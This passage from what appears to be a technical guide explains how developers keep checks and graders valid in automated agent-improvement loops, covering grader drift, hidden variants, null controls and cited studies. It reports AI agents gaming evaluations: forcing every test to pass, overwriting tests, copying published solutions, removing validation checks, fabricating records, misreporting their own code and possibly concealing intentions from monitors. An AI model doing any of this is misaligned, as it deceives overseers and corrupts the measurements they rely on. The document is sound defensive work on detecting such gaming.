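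Grading by meaning can create new weaknesses. On SearchQA, a benchmark of quiz questions with search results, the judges accepted answers that hedged by adding an alternative name in brackets. The benchmark was meant to test how well models use search results, but the repaired version no longer measured this well because the models mostly answered from memory. Removing the search results lowered GPT-5.4 nano's score only from 84.2 to 81.9 percent, and the two other models scored slightly higher without them.

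#### Hidden variants

A hidden variant tests the same requirement with different details, such as other names, numbers or files. If a candidate does well on the visible tasks but much worse on the variants, it is probably overfitted to the visible tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses this idea to detect cheating in tasks with tabular data. Its public data contain a planted shortcut that the held-out data lack, so any gain from the shortcut disappears on the held-out data.

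Suppose the fictional agent, given a new file, solves 30 of the 40 visible tasks and 22 of their 40 variants. It solves 11 tasks only in their visible form and three only as variants. If both forms were equally hard, a gap this large in favour of the visible tasks would occur about 3 percent of the time. The variants may simply be harder, so the developers should also measure the gap with the file the agent used before the loop began.

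If hidden task variants use the same grader as the visible tasks, they do not expose a shortcut in that grader. They also stop working as hidden tests if the gate uses them to choose candidates in every round.

#### Inspecting changes for leaked answers

An inspector can look for leaked answers in a candidate before the agent uses it. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) needs this inspection because its proposer learns from attempts the agent made after seeing the correct answers. A separate agent compares each edited file with the failed questions and their answers, and scores it from 0 to 1 for leakage. It rejects a change if any file scores above 0.8 or gains more than five worked examples. The proposer receives the reason and may revise the change up to three times.

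Without this inspection, accuracy on a set of questions about telecommunications networks fell from 86.9 to 80.1 percent. The comparison covers one dataset and one model and has no error range. It doesn't separate the effect of the leak check from that of the limit on examples, or show how many leaks got through. A language model should recognise more paraphrased answers than a word search, but explaining each rejection may teach the proposer how to disguise the next leaked answer.

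#### Isolating the grader

The grader should run in a separate environment after the agent has finished, with its own copies of the tests and answers. Otherwise, the agent can tamper with the results. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a team at Berkeley that built an agent to demonstrate this. It scored 100 percent on SWE-bench Verified by making every test report a pass. Isolation prevents this tampering but does not fix faults in the grading itself. The agent may also find answers online unless the developers restrict its network access.

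An isolated grader can also leak information through the results it returns. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol use intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Returning less detail and allowing fewer submissions reduce the leak, but they also give an honest agent less feedback.

#### Reading samples of accepted work

Some cheating shows up only when someone reads what the agent did. *Every Model Cheats* cites an audit of 464 successful attempts on Cybench, a benchmark of security tasks. In 16 of them, or 3.4 percent, the agent had searched for a published solution or overwritten the tests. At that rate, someone who reads 20 successful attempts at random has about a 50 percent chance of finding at least one case, and reading about 86 raises the chance to 95 percent.

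In an improvement loop, the reader can do better by starting with the tasks that only the new candidate solved, because these produced its lead. There are only eight in the fictional round. The reader should compare the agent's description of its work with the code. peralice at first thought the grader had flagged some of Fable 5.2's attempts by mistake, but the model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code.

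OpenAI also gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, the agents found models that removed validation checks blocking their progress and models that fabricated records. This kind of search can reveal forms of gaming nobody had thought of, but it does not show how often they occur in ordinary work.

#### Comparing tests with real use

If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, developers can make the test more realistic or measure the same behaviour in real use. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has built test scenarios from real internal records. The company concedes that its measures of test recognition are imperfect. In the fictional project, the developers could compare how often slow tests stop running after ordinary work with how often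 they stop after the selection tasks. If the two sets of tasks are similar enough, this comparison works even when the agent never writes about being tested.

#### Keeping a detector out of the gate

A detector can also be gamed. If a gate rejects candidates whenever the agent writes about the grader, selection may favour instructions that make the agent write less about the grader without changing its behaviour. METR sees a similar danger in training, and welcomes that OpenAI does not train its models to avoid suspicious reasoning, since such training could teach them to conceal their intentions. If later models showed much less misconduct, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to evade detection. Developers can reduce this risk by rejecting candidates for forbidden actions, such as opening a grading file, and using the written reasoning only to decide which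 attempts a person should read.

### What happens after a repair

Once the proposer can read a repaired check or learn from its verdicts, it starts gaming that check too. Zeng and colleagues observed this when they reran several loops with repaired graders in place from the start. On SpreadsheetBench, SkillOpt-Lite gained 5.8 points with one model, using instructions that avoided functions the repaired grader could not calculate.

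Another method, AHE, which rewrites the agent's code, exposed a different weakness. The repaired grader compared only values, so an agent could pass by writing the value even when the user wanted a formula. With two of the three models, AHE gained 11 to 13 points on tasks that asked for a formula, but only 3 to 4 on other tasks.

A repair can also leave part of the original shortcut in place. Some multiple-choice questions in LiveMathematicianBench include an option stating that a stronger result can be proven, and this option was correct all 85 times it appeared. For the new runs, Zeng and colleagues added it to other questions as a wrong answer, so that it was correct half the time. One model normally answered about 34 percent of these questions correctly, so always choosing the option would still raise its score. The loops gained 3.8 and 5.2 points with this model, entirely on questions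 that contained the option.

These remaining shortcuts were much smaller than the original ones, so the repairs were worthwhile. After each repair, developers should rescore the incumbent, because it may have been selected for using the old shortcut and would otherwise keep a score that candidates without the shortcut cannot beat. They should also audit the next large gain as they did the last one. If they publish the repaired check, they can describe the requirement and keep some test cases private, though the private cases also become less reliable with reuse.

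## Keeping checks valid and affordable as tasks, models and graders change

A check can lose its value even if no candidate games it. Users may bring different tasks, the developers may switch to another proposer, or the company behind a model-based grader may update it. The check also takes money and staff time to run for as long as it stays in the gate.

### Four kinds of drift

Suppose the fictional coding agent worked mostly on server code when its developers chose the 40 tasks, and half its work is now on a mobile app. The agent may still solve as many of the 40 tasks, but its score is a worse measure of its daily work. Similarly, a fixed model-based grader can agree less with the intended human standard because the cases it receives have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift.

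A new proposer makes different mistakes. The check on slow tests may stop rejecting anything because the new model never switches tests off. It may also leave debugging code in finished patches, which no check covers.

Upgrading a grader can change which items are selected even when the items stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes an upgrade from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 in a pipeline that scores proposals and selects the top 30 percent. The new version gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, and 59 percent of the selected set changed. A random selection would have changed 70 percent on average, so the new set overlapped with the old one little more than a random set would.

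The paper separates three effects of a new grader version. The grader may become stricter or more lenient overall, which keeps the ranking the same but makes a fixed pass mark harder or easier to reach. It may weigh the criteria differently, which changes the ranking. It may also use fewer distinct scores, which creates ties. New instructions can change a grader even when its model stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) does this by telling a model to give the lower score whenever it is unsure between two.

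If every candidate eventually passes a check, the check no longer helps to choose between them, though it may still guard against regression. For example, an agent may pass only because of one line in its instruction file, and a later rewrite could remove that line.

Developers can tell these cases apart if they save some old outputs for regrading and regularly ask people to judge a sample of recent work.

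| What has changed | Verdicts on saved outputs | Agreement with people on recent work | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tasks | same | often falls | complaints about work that the tests do not include |
| The proposer | same | may fall | some checks stop rejecting, and new kinds of fault get through |
| The grader | different | may rise or fall | scores jump when the new version arrives |
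| Every candidate now passes | same | may stay the same | pass rates near 100 percent and many ties |

Before they treat a different verdict as drift, the developers need to know how much a model-based grader's scores normally vary.

### What drift does to a check's value

In the main example, the independent check stops 14 harmful candidates out of every 100, and each would have done one unit of harm. Suppose the proposer improves, so that the harm the check stops halves every 200 candidates. However long the loop runs, the total is then

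$$0.14 \times \frac{200}{\ln 2} \approx 40 \text{ units}$$

The check cost 50 units to build, so it never repays its cost. Without drift it would have done so after about 395 candidates.

False rejections make the result worse. If the check keeps rejecting 1.35 helpful candidates per 100, it starts to lose more than it gains after about 675 candidates. Developers who retired it at that point would have gained 27 units, before subtracting the 50 units it took to build. The gain would cover all 50 only if the harm took at least 365 candidates to halve.

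A simpler check with the same rates that took 20 units to build would break even after about 250 candidates, even at the original rate of drift. Developers who change their proposer often should therefore prefer checks that take few resources to build, or checks on results that matter whichever model writes the candidates.

### How a time limit can hide a decline

An automated gate has to return a verdict, so it cannot test a candidate forever. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automated gate can return a verdict on every possible program and accept all the real improvements and nothing else. For any such gate, one can construct a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then answers wrongly if the gate accepts it and correctly if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is a mistake. Hiding the gate's code makes such a candidate harder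 to write, but the candidate still exists.

A time limit blocks this construction, because the candidate would have to run the whole gate before answering and could not finish in time. With a time limit and a fixed number of candidates, a gate can find an improvement whenever one of the candidates has a higher timed score. This guarantee covers only the timed score, and Moser and colleagues show that the true score, which also counts correct answers that arrive late, can fall with every accepted change. The table shows their construction applied to ten tasks.

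| Version | Right within the limit | Right but too late | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| After 4 changes | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| After 5 changes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each change makes the program fast enough on one task but makes it fail another that it used to solve after the time limit. After five changes, the timed score has risen from 0 to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. A rule against losing solved tasks would not prevent this, because the lost tasks already counted as unsolved.

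The proof shows that such a decline is possible but doesn't show that it is common. It could plausibly happen in the fictional loop if a rewrite told the agent to finish quickly and the agent stopped testing unusual inputs on long tasks. If users would not wait for a late answer, it has no value to them, and the timed score measures what they need.

Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the usual limit in each round and occasionally re-evaluating with a larger one. The larger limit must be long enough for slow answers to finish. In the fictional loop, the developers could run the current file and the one from ten rounds earlier on all 40 tasks. If the longer limit tripled the cost per attempt, this comparison would cost about $202. Repeating it every ten rounds would add about 15 percent to the cost of running the candidates. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the decline could grow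 if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these tests.

### Changing a grader and keeping scores comparable

A newer grader may be no better than the old one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases as graders on four datasets. Among neighbouring versions, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3 brought a robust gain. Stronger graders were less biased by the order and length of the answers, but some bias remained.

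New scoring instructions carry a similar risk. *PromptOps* warns that a revision that corrects known mistakes can introduce errors in cases the grader used to judge well. Developers should therefore compare the old and new graders case by case, as well as by average accuracy.

Developers can keep scores comparable by changing the grader only between runs. They then choose the new grader using a fixed set of labelled cases and use it to re-score the older candidates they still need. The Red Queen Gödel Machine does this within one long search by dividing it into periods and freezing the grader during each.

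Freezing covers the model, its settings and its instructions. Iacob and colleagues warn that updates by the model's provider can undermine the freeze. Developers can reduce this risk by running a model whose weights they have stored, or by regularly regrading saved outputs.

#### Choosing the successor

At the end of each period, the system ranks the current grader and its challengers by a cautious estimate of their accuracy on the labelled cases. The estimate is the 5 percent quantile of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *F*, where *S* and *F* are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts. A grader with 80 right verdicts out of 100 scores about 0.73, while a challenger with nine out of ten scores only 0.64 because it has been tested on fewer cases. The system replaces the current grader only if a challenger scores higher.

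This comparison is as noisy as any other. If two graders disagree on whether 10 of 100 cases are correct, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 3 points. Picking the best of many challengers is also subject to the winner's curse, so Iacob and colleagues reserve a further set of labelled cases to measure the chosen grader after the search.

#### Re-scoring old candidates

Suppose the incumbent scored 70 with the old grader, and the new grader scores the same work 8 points lower. A candidate that is 5 points better would score 67 and lose. The developers therefore have to regrade the incumbent's saved outputs before testing the next candidate. They do not need to run the agent again, and results from ordinary tests remain valid because those tests do not use the grader.

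After replacing a grader and deleting its scores, the Red Queen system regrades an old candidate only when the search returns to it. The interval between possible grader replacements also doubles each time. Over a run of 12,288 evaluations, this schedule limits the total to at most 24,576 regradings, even if the system regrades every earlier result at each replacement. Regrading every earlier result after each evaluation could take about 75 million regradings.

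Regrading may leave some items unscored. In *Who Drifted*, a content filter prevented the stricter grader from scoring 3 of 1,498 items in one dataset. Developers should compare two versions of a system only on items that the new grader has scored for both.

#### What replacement achieved

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks, the Red Queen search found a coding agent that solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1 percent), compared with 21 (75.0 percent) for a search with fixed evaluation. This is a difference of only two tasks. The Red Queen search also used a signal from a code reviewer that the other search lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing that reviewer.

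In a smaller experiment on writing scientific papers, Iacob and colleagues first used one fixed reviewer throughout the search. The search ended with a writer whose 75 validation papers were all accepted, so the reviewer could no longer distinguish good papers from bad ones. When they replaced the reviewer but kept the old scores, the ranking of candidates hardly changed. This supports deleting or regrading the old scores, which can otherwise outweigh the new reviewer's scores.

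The benefit for grader accuracy is less certain. The full system's grader matched human grades exactly on 67.3 percent of 548 mathematical proofs, compared with 56.0 percent without replacement. The 95 percent intervals overlap, and a control that used the same grader to guide the search throughout reached 65.7 percent.

### How the fixed set ages

A fixed set of labelled cases keeps graders comparable over time, but it can become outdated too. The set for paper reviews contained human-written papers with known decisions. The best reviewer from the search with fixed evaluation judged 88 percent of the held-out papers correctly and accepted 45 percent of them. It accepted between 64 and 86 percent of the papers produced by three AI writers. Testing on the labelled set could not reveal this difference because the set contained no AI-written papers.

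Iacob and colleagues responded by adding AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarding the new reviewer for rejecting them. The new reviewer accepted 32 percent of human papers and 29 to 31 percent of papers by the two writers from the Red Queen search. It was 80 percent accurate on the human papers, compared with 84 percent for the old reviewer. No human expert judged the AI-written papers, so the similar acceptance rates do not show that the new reviewer was fair. In a development loop, people should label the new cases before developers use them to choose a grader.

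A fixed set of labelled cases also becomes less useful as it is reused. If each new grader must judge at least one more case correctly than the one it replaces, 100 cases allow at most 100 replacements. A grader that judges all 100 correctly can never be replaced, however badly it judges new kinds of work. If some labels are wrong, graders that repeat those errors also score higher.

Developers can add a batch of recent cases to the labelled set at regular intervals and report the grader's accuracy on the old and new batches separately. They should also ask people to relabel a few old cases without seeing the earlier labels. If the new labels often differ from the old ones, the standard has changed or was never clear, and a new grader would not solve that problem. When developers change the labelled set, they need to measure both the current grader and its challengers on the new version.

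### Replacing tasks that every candidate passes

Developers can replace tasks that have become too easy with harder versions. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes CUA-SEE, which does this for agents that operate desktop software. It began with 100 tasks from OSWorld, an existing benchmark, and developed each over four rounds. Each new version had to keep the original task's central demand, but could add steps, require more precision or involve more of the application's features.

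The system revises each task's verifier along with the task. It keeps the parts that test unchanged requirements, updates those whose requirements have changed, removes obsolete parts and adds new ones. A separate agent that has not seen the verifier then produces a finished state that should pass, which can reveal whether the verifier rejects correct work. Deliberately wrong states test whether it accepts faulty work.

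The average score of five agents fell from 60.6 in the first round to 47.5 in the fourth. The system used attempts by only three of these agents to develop the tasks. Scores fell by an average of 13.4 points for those three and 12.7 for the other two, so the tasks also became harder for agents whose attempts were not used to develop them.

The harder tasks did not clearly separate the agents better. The best agent led the worst by 8.8 points in the first round and by 9.6 in the fourth, when full success had fallen to 13 to 19 percent of tasks. Wang and colleagues report larger differences within individual applications. Developers choosing between candidates should therefore look for tasks on which the candidates get different results, since tasks that all of them pass or all of them fail don't help to distinguish them.

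Revised verifiers also make mistakes. People agreed with CUA-SEE's verifiers on 84 percent of 400 attempts by one agent. Agreement rose from 81 to 89 percent over the four rounds, which suggests the verifiers did not get worse as the tasks became more complicated.

After replacing tasks, developers have to run both the incumbent and the candidates on the new ones. If the incumbent solved 36 of the old 40 tasks and solves 22 of the new 40, the drop comes from the change in tasks rather than a decline in the agent. Keeping a few old tasks unchanged helps detect a real decline.

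### What upkeep costs

#### Running the checks

Repeated attempts can make regression tests expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 attempts per scenario, or 5,000 attempts for 50 scenarios. At an assumed $5 to $15 per attempt for complex agents, the test would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 attempts, or about 3 cents each. At the fictional agent's $0.84 per attempt, the test would cost $4,200.

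Sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, reduced the number of attempts by 78 percent in these experiments. The same reduction would lower the $4,200 to about $920. Bhardwaj also recommends running some checks on recorded attempts, so the agent does no new work. The fictional check on slow tests already works this way because it reads finished patches.

Developers can save more by running expensive checks only on a candidate that is about to be accepted. In a round with four rewrites, the gate runs the regression checks on the top scorer first. If that candidate fails, the gate runs them on the next highest scorer. Every accepted candidate still has to pass every check, but most of the others skip the expensive checks unless they are in the sample used to measure overlap.

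#### Unstable tests

An unstable test sometimes fails even though the code has not changed. Bhardwaj cites earlier research in which such tests caused 2 to 16 percent of test failures in large software projects. That range is for ordinary software, and AI agents add more variation.

If each of 40 tests fails by chance 1 percent of the time, 33 percent of harmless candidates fail at least one. Rerunning each failed test once, and rejecting the candidate only if that test fails again, lowers the share of harmless candidates rejected to 0.4 percent. But a real fault that makes a test fail half the time would then get through 75 percent of the time instead of 50. Developers should repair unstable tests where they can and use reruns only where missing an occasional fault would do little damage.

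#### Investigating rejections

Someone also has to investigate whether each rejection was right. The check in the main example at first rejects about 15 candidates per 100 that would pass the rest of the gate, and 9 percent of these rejections are wrong. If each investigation takes 20 minutes, the 15 take about five hours. After 600 candidates with the drift described above, the check stops only 1.75 harmful candidates per 100, and 44 percent of its rejections are wrong. A rising share of wrong rejections therefore shows that a check is becoming less useful, even if it wrongly rejects no more candidates than before.

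#### Workarounds for weaker models

Developers often add code to compensate for a model's tendencies, and that code can remain after the model is replaced. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes such workarounds in Joshi's own agent software. For example, the program retries up to twice when the model sends an empty reply, and sends up to three reminders when the model announces work but does not start it.

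These workarounds can misfire. In one failure Joshi lists, a question triggered a reminder to start work. Joshi requires a limit on every workaround and shows the user a record each time one is triggered. Developers can also use these records to find workarounds that no longer do anything.

Adding an instruction may not stop the habit. Joshi told a model not to repeat itself, but the model still wrote duplicate closing messages as often as before. The paper recommends counting a habit in ten real runs before such a change and ten after. Samples this small reveal only large effects. If the habit occurs in three of the first ten runs and none of the second ten, a split that favourable would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time. If it occurs in four of the first ten and none of the second, the figure is 4 percent.

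The same comparison can help developers decide whether a new model still needs an old workaround. They run the model without the workaround and count how often the behavior it was meant to prevent returns. Even if the behavior never returns in ten runs, its true rate could be as high as 26 percent, so developers need more runs before removing a workaround that guards against serious damage.

### Keeping, rewriting or retiring a check

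Before judging an old check by its recent rejections, developers should plant a defect to confirm that the check still works. Its value is then the harm it will prevent, minus the benefit lost when it rejects good changes and the resources needed to run and maintain it.

| What the developers find | What to do |
|---|---|
| The check still prevents more harm than it costs | Keep it for every candidate that could be accepted |
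| The fault now takes a form that the check misses, or its verdicts no longer match people's | Rewrite it if enough candidates are still to come |
| The fault has become rare, and developers could reverse the damage | Run the check at intervals |
| The requirement no longer applies, another check covers it, or upkeep costs more than the harm the check could prevent | Retire it |

Rewriting a check is worthwhile only if the loop then runs long enough. After 400 candidates, the check in the example stops a quarter as much harm as at the start. Suppose a rewrite takes effort equivalent to 10 units of benefit and restores the original rate, which then halves every 200 candidates again. The rewrite adds about 9 units of benefit over the next 100 candidates and 15 over the next 200. The added benefit matches the effort after about 115 candidates, or 29 rounds.

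For a check run at intervals, let *k* be the cost of running it once, *f* the chance that a fault gets into the system in a given round, and *d* the damage per round until someone finds it. If *f* is small, the cheapest interval in rounds is about

$$n=\sqrt{\frac{2k}{fd}}$$

Suppose the check costs $34, and each round has a 1 percent chance of introducing a fault that does $20 of damage in every round it remains. The best interval between checks is about 18 rounds. If the damage is $2,000 per round, the interval falls to about two rounds, and running the check every round is the safer choice. The formula does not apply to irreversible damage, such as a leaked password, so a check against such damage has to run before every acceptance.

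A long period without rejections is not enough reason to retire a check. If a working check has rejected none of 300 independent candidates, the fault it looks for could still occur in up to 1 percent of them. If that fault does one unit of harm, the check can be expected to prevent at most 0.01 units per candidate, which doesn't justify a running cost of 0.05 units. But if the fault does 100 units of harm, the check could prevent up to one unit per candidate, so it is worth keeping.

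Developers should store a retired check with its planted defects and the reason they retired it. When they switch to a new proposer, they can run the old check on the proposer's first few dozen candidates without blocking any, and restore the check if the fault it detects has come back.

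## Measuring whether later candidates were selected better

The calculations so far estimate how much a check should improve selection. To test whether it does, developers can run the same candidates through the gate with and without the check and compare the selections.

### Comparing two gates on the same candidates

The developers first save every candidate from several later rounds, including the rejected ones, along with the incumbent each had to beat. These rounds must come after the developers wrote the check, since the check would otherwise get credit for catching the failure that inspired it. Both gates then choose from each round's candidates, using the same attempts at the same selection tasks, and either gate may keep the incumbent. Where the choices differ, the developers run both chosen versions on tasks that neither the gates nor the proposer has used.

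In the fictional round described at the start, the gate with the regression check chose the third rewrite, but without the check it would have chosen the fourth. Suppose adding the check changes the choice in six of 20 rounds, and the versions chosen with the check are 5 points better on average in those six. In the other 14 rounds the choice is the same either way, so the difference is zero and needs no measurement. The check then improves the choice by an average of 5 × 6/20 = 1.5 points per round.

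The fresh tasks have to measure what the check protects, because counting only solved tasks might favour the gate that lacks the check. The developers should decide beforehand how heavily to count a broken function, and look for broken functions with tests that neither gate runs.

Both gates should also get the same budget. If the new check adds $34 per round, the same $34 could pay for running the old gate's leading candidate on all 40 tasks a second time, which might improve the old gate's choice just as much.

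Fixing the pool leaves out a gate's effect on which candidates are proposed, because the proposer starts each round from the version the gate kept. Measuring this effect requires running the complete loop with each gate, from the same starting version, enough times to average out the differences between runs. The fixed pool takes much less compute and is the better place to start.

### What the loop's own records leave open

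Comparing the rounds before a new check with the rounds after it can mislead, because the rounds differ in more than the check. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) illustrates the problem with two improvers (procedures that propose changes) and two versions of a system, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver can raise A by 0.1 and B by 0.8. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one appears better by 0.7, although they are equally good. A before-and-after comparison often underrates a new check instead, because the check judges later rounds, when good candidates are rarer.

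A rising rejection rate also doesn't show that selection improved. The rate can rise because the new gate stops more of the harmful candidates, because the proposer writes worse ones, or because the gate rejects good ones.

A long list of checks can miss the main goal. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop that accepted a change only after replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. In 123 rounds, the robot never succeeded at its target task. The evaluator for reaching used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

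### A loop in which nothing improves

Scores rise even when no candidate is better than the starting version, so a rising score alone does not show improvement. Chen and colleagues calculate how much scores rise in this case and call the result the null-loop benchmark. Their loop accepts any candidate that scores above the incumbent, and each score contains an independent error with standard deviation σ.

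The first candidate beats the starting version half the time. The second is accepted only if it has the highest of three scores, which happens a third of the time, and so on. After *N* candidates, the expected number of accepted changes *A* and the expected rise in the score *G* are

$$A=\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac{1}{N+1},\qquad G=\sigma\,\kappa_{N+1}$$

where κ is again the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. The expected gain on fresh tasks is zero, provided the audit's own errors average zero.

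In the ten runs of the unchanged instruction file described earlier, the agent solved 21, 18, 23, 20, 22, 19, 21, 24, 20 and 22 tasks. If a loop treated the first run as the incumbent and the other nine as candidates, it would accept the run that solved 23 and then the run that solved 24. It would report two improvements and a gain of three tasks, although the file never changed. The formulas predict 1.9 accepted changes and a gain of 1.54 × 1.8 = 2.8 tasks.

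With four useless rewrites in each of 20 rounds, the loop scores 80 candidates, and the expected gain is 2.43 × 1.8 = 4.4 tasks, or 11 percentage points. A gate applied only to the best rewrite of each round accepts about 3.3 changes, compared with 4.0 if it is applied to every rewrite in turn. The final score is the same either way, because it is the highest of 81 scores.

Real loops depart from these assumptions. Candidates tested on the same tasks share some of their errors, and if they shared all of them, no useless candidate would ever score above the incumbent. Proposers also adapt to earlier results. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the benchmark as a reference point, not an upper limit.

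Developers can measure how much their loop's score rises by luck alone with a null control, in which they run the loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help, such as copies of the incumbent. If the score rises much more in the real loop, the difference probably has some cause besides luck, though that cause may be overfitting or gaming.

#### When the audit shares the gate's errors

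Fresh tasks do not remove an error that the audit's grader shares with the gate. Suppose the gate uses a model that overrates long patches, and this bias alone has let selection raise the gate's scores by 6 points. If the audit's grader has the same bias but half as strong, Chen and colleagues' formula implies that the audit overstates the gain by 3 points.

In a cited self-play experiment, the pass rate from a model's own judge rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy on a hidden exact test stayed at 20 percent. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the errors. Developers who add a model as a check should audit it with executable tests or human labels, because another model may favour the same candidates as the first judge.

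### What published studies report

Chen and colleagues also surveyed how researchers test claims of recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps improve the process that improves it. They searched for the phrase and close variants and found 114 eligible studies. The table covers the 90 that apply the label to their own system.

| Evidence reported | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 90% |
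| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 60% |
| Comparison with another method at a matched budget | 37% |
| At least two complete runs of the loop, each audited | 22% |
| Null control | 19% |
| Acceptance rule that allows for noise | 19% |

The second figure is probably too high. An AI assistant proposed most of the classifications, and in a random sample only 81 percent of its proposals matched the final human-reviewed classifications. Among the self-described studies in that sample, 45 percent used tasks that had not been used for selection, and 14 percent audited repeated runs. The survey also records only what researchers reported, so some may have run controls they did not mention.

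Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only four start an earlier and a later improver from identical versions of a system with the same budget. One of the four, *MetaRSI*, used the original improver on one copy of a released system and the updated improver on another. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. Developers can compare gates over whole runs in the same way.

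### Changing the tests and measuring what follows

*Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the direct comparison because it gives two gates the same fixed pool of revisions. GPT-5.4 wrote 64 revisions of each of eight modules in the harness of a small coding agent. Some were meant to preserve the module's behaviour and others to change it, for example by storing the result of a function whose answer can change. After two people checked the revisions, 470 remained, of which 217 changed behaviour.

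One gate ran the project's own tests. The other ran a test suite that a language model had written through repeated search for small suites that run most of the code and catch most of the deliberately planted defects. The generated suite rejected 59.9 percent of the behaviour-changing revisions, compared with 25.3 percent for the project's tests. It also rejected 10 of the 253 harmless revisions, while the project's tests rejected none.

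These figures allow an estimate of what the new suite would add to the old tests. The old tests let 162 behaviour-changing revisions through. The counts for each module imply that the new suite stopped between 75 and 102 of these, an added catch rate of 46 to 63 percent. Its added rejection rate is 4 percent.

The gain was largest where the old tests were weakest. The share of behaviour-changing revisions rejected rose from 6 to 60 percent in the module that turns messages into text, but only from 53 to 59 percent in the agent's main loop. Cheng and colleagues explain that the new suite also tests details such as separators and default values.

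The proposer, the pool and the final labels were the same for both gates, but the budgets differed. Generating the new suite required model calls, though each decision then took 3.5 seconds instead of 5.9. The labels measure only whether behaviour changed. A gate of this kind would tend to reject a rewrite that deliberately changes behaviour for the better. Cheng and colleagues do not report whether the agent performed better after a loop had used the new suite.

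*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) did measure later performance, using 30 file-handling tasks from MCPMark, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. For each task, a model wrote an evaluator, which stayed fixed while a search improved the agent's workflow. The benchmark's own verifier, which the search could not access, measured the results. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, the number of tasks solved rose from 6 to 18. With Claude, it rose from 27 to 30, a difference that could be due to chance.

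Three of GLM-5.2's final results passed the generated evaluator but failed the benchmark's verifier. In one case, eight empty folders each needed a placeholder file, but the evaluator checked for only five. A program then listed the differences between each wrong result and a correct one by Claude. A model wrote test cases for the relevant differences and revised the evaluator. The revised evaluator had to accept Claude's result, reject the wrong one and leave all earlier verdicts unchanged.

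The revised evaluators rejected all three wrong results, so the loop stopped accepting failures. When the search ran again, however, GLM-5.2 solved only the task with the folders. On the other two, it repeated errors that the revised evaluators already caught. Writing the revisions used less than 1 percent of the tokens in this stage, and the renewed search used the rest.

This second search used the same proposer, agent and final measure, but it produced new candidates, so the pool changed. There was also no comparison search with the same number of extra rounds but without the revision, so the newly solved task may be partly due to the additional attempts.

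The larger gains over the first round have the same weakness, and each condition ran only once. The verifier also scored the same 30 tasks that the search had used, so the results show improvement under an independent grader but don't show whether it extends to new tasks.

The method depends on that independent grader to find the wrong results. Li and colleagues considered flagging every accepted GLM-5.2 result that differed from Claude's, which would have caught all three failures but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct results.

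### What the next update can undo

Selecting the candidate that is better now can still leave the system worse off after the next change. Dutta, Padala and colleagues (2026), in *Third Eye*, tested this with five small language models that trained on their own corrected answers to mathematics or programming problems. In each of 64 runs, a model produced three candidates, each trained on two corrections that had passed a verifier. Every candidate then went through one further update, which was repeated three times with newly generated corrections.

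One set of questions determined which candidate was selected, and a separate set measured all the versions. The score is the average change in accuracy from the original model across three kinds of question: the kind used in training, related but different problems, and general knowledge. The table shows the selected candidate's score and the average score of all three candidates, in percentage points.

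| Model | Average, at once | Selected, at once | Average, after one more update | Selected, after one more update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.75 | −0.44 | −1.55 | −1.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.87 | +0.28 | −3.71 | −3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.20 | −3.42 | −7.56 | −5.92 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −3.65 | −3.41 | −8.02 | −7.67 |

The selected candidate did better than the average one in every column pair, so selection seems to have helped a little. But after the second update, every model scored below the version that had never been updated. Comparing only two ways of selecting would not have shown this, so the baselines should include a model that is never updated.

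For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B together, the selected candidates initially scored almost the same as the original, but lost 1.78 points in the second update (95 percent interval from 0.68 to 2.88). Most of that loss came from Llama-3.2-3B. The result for Qwen3-8B was inconclusive. General knowledge changed little in the models that lost most, so a gate that tested only for forgetting would not have detected most of the damage.

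Dutta and colleagues also tried a stricter rule on these two models. It accepted a candidate only if accuracy rose on the trained kind of question and did not fall on the other two kinds. The result was 0.27 points below never updating, with an interval from 0.80 below to 0.21 above. The rule was therefore better than always updating, but there is no evidence that it was better than never updating.

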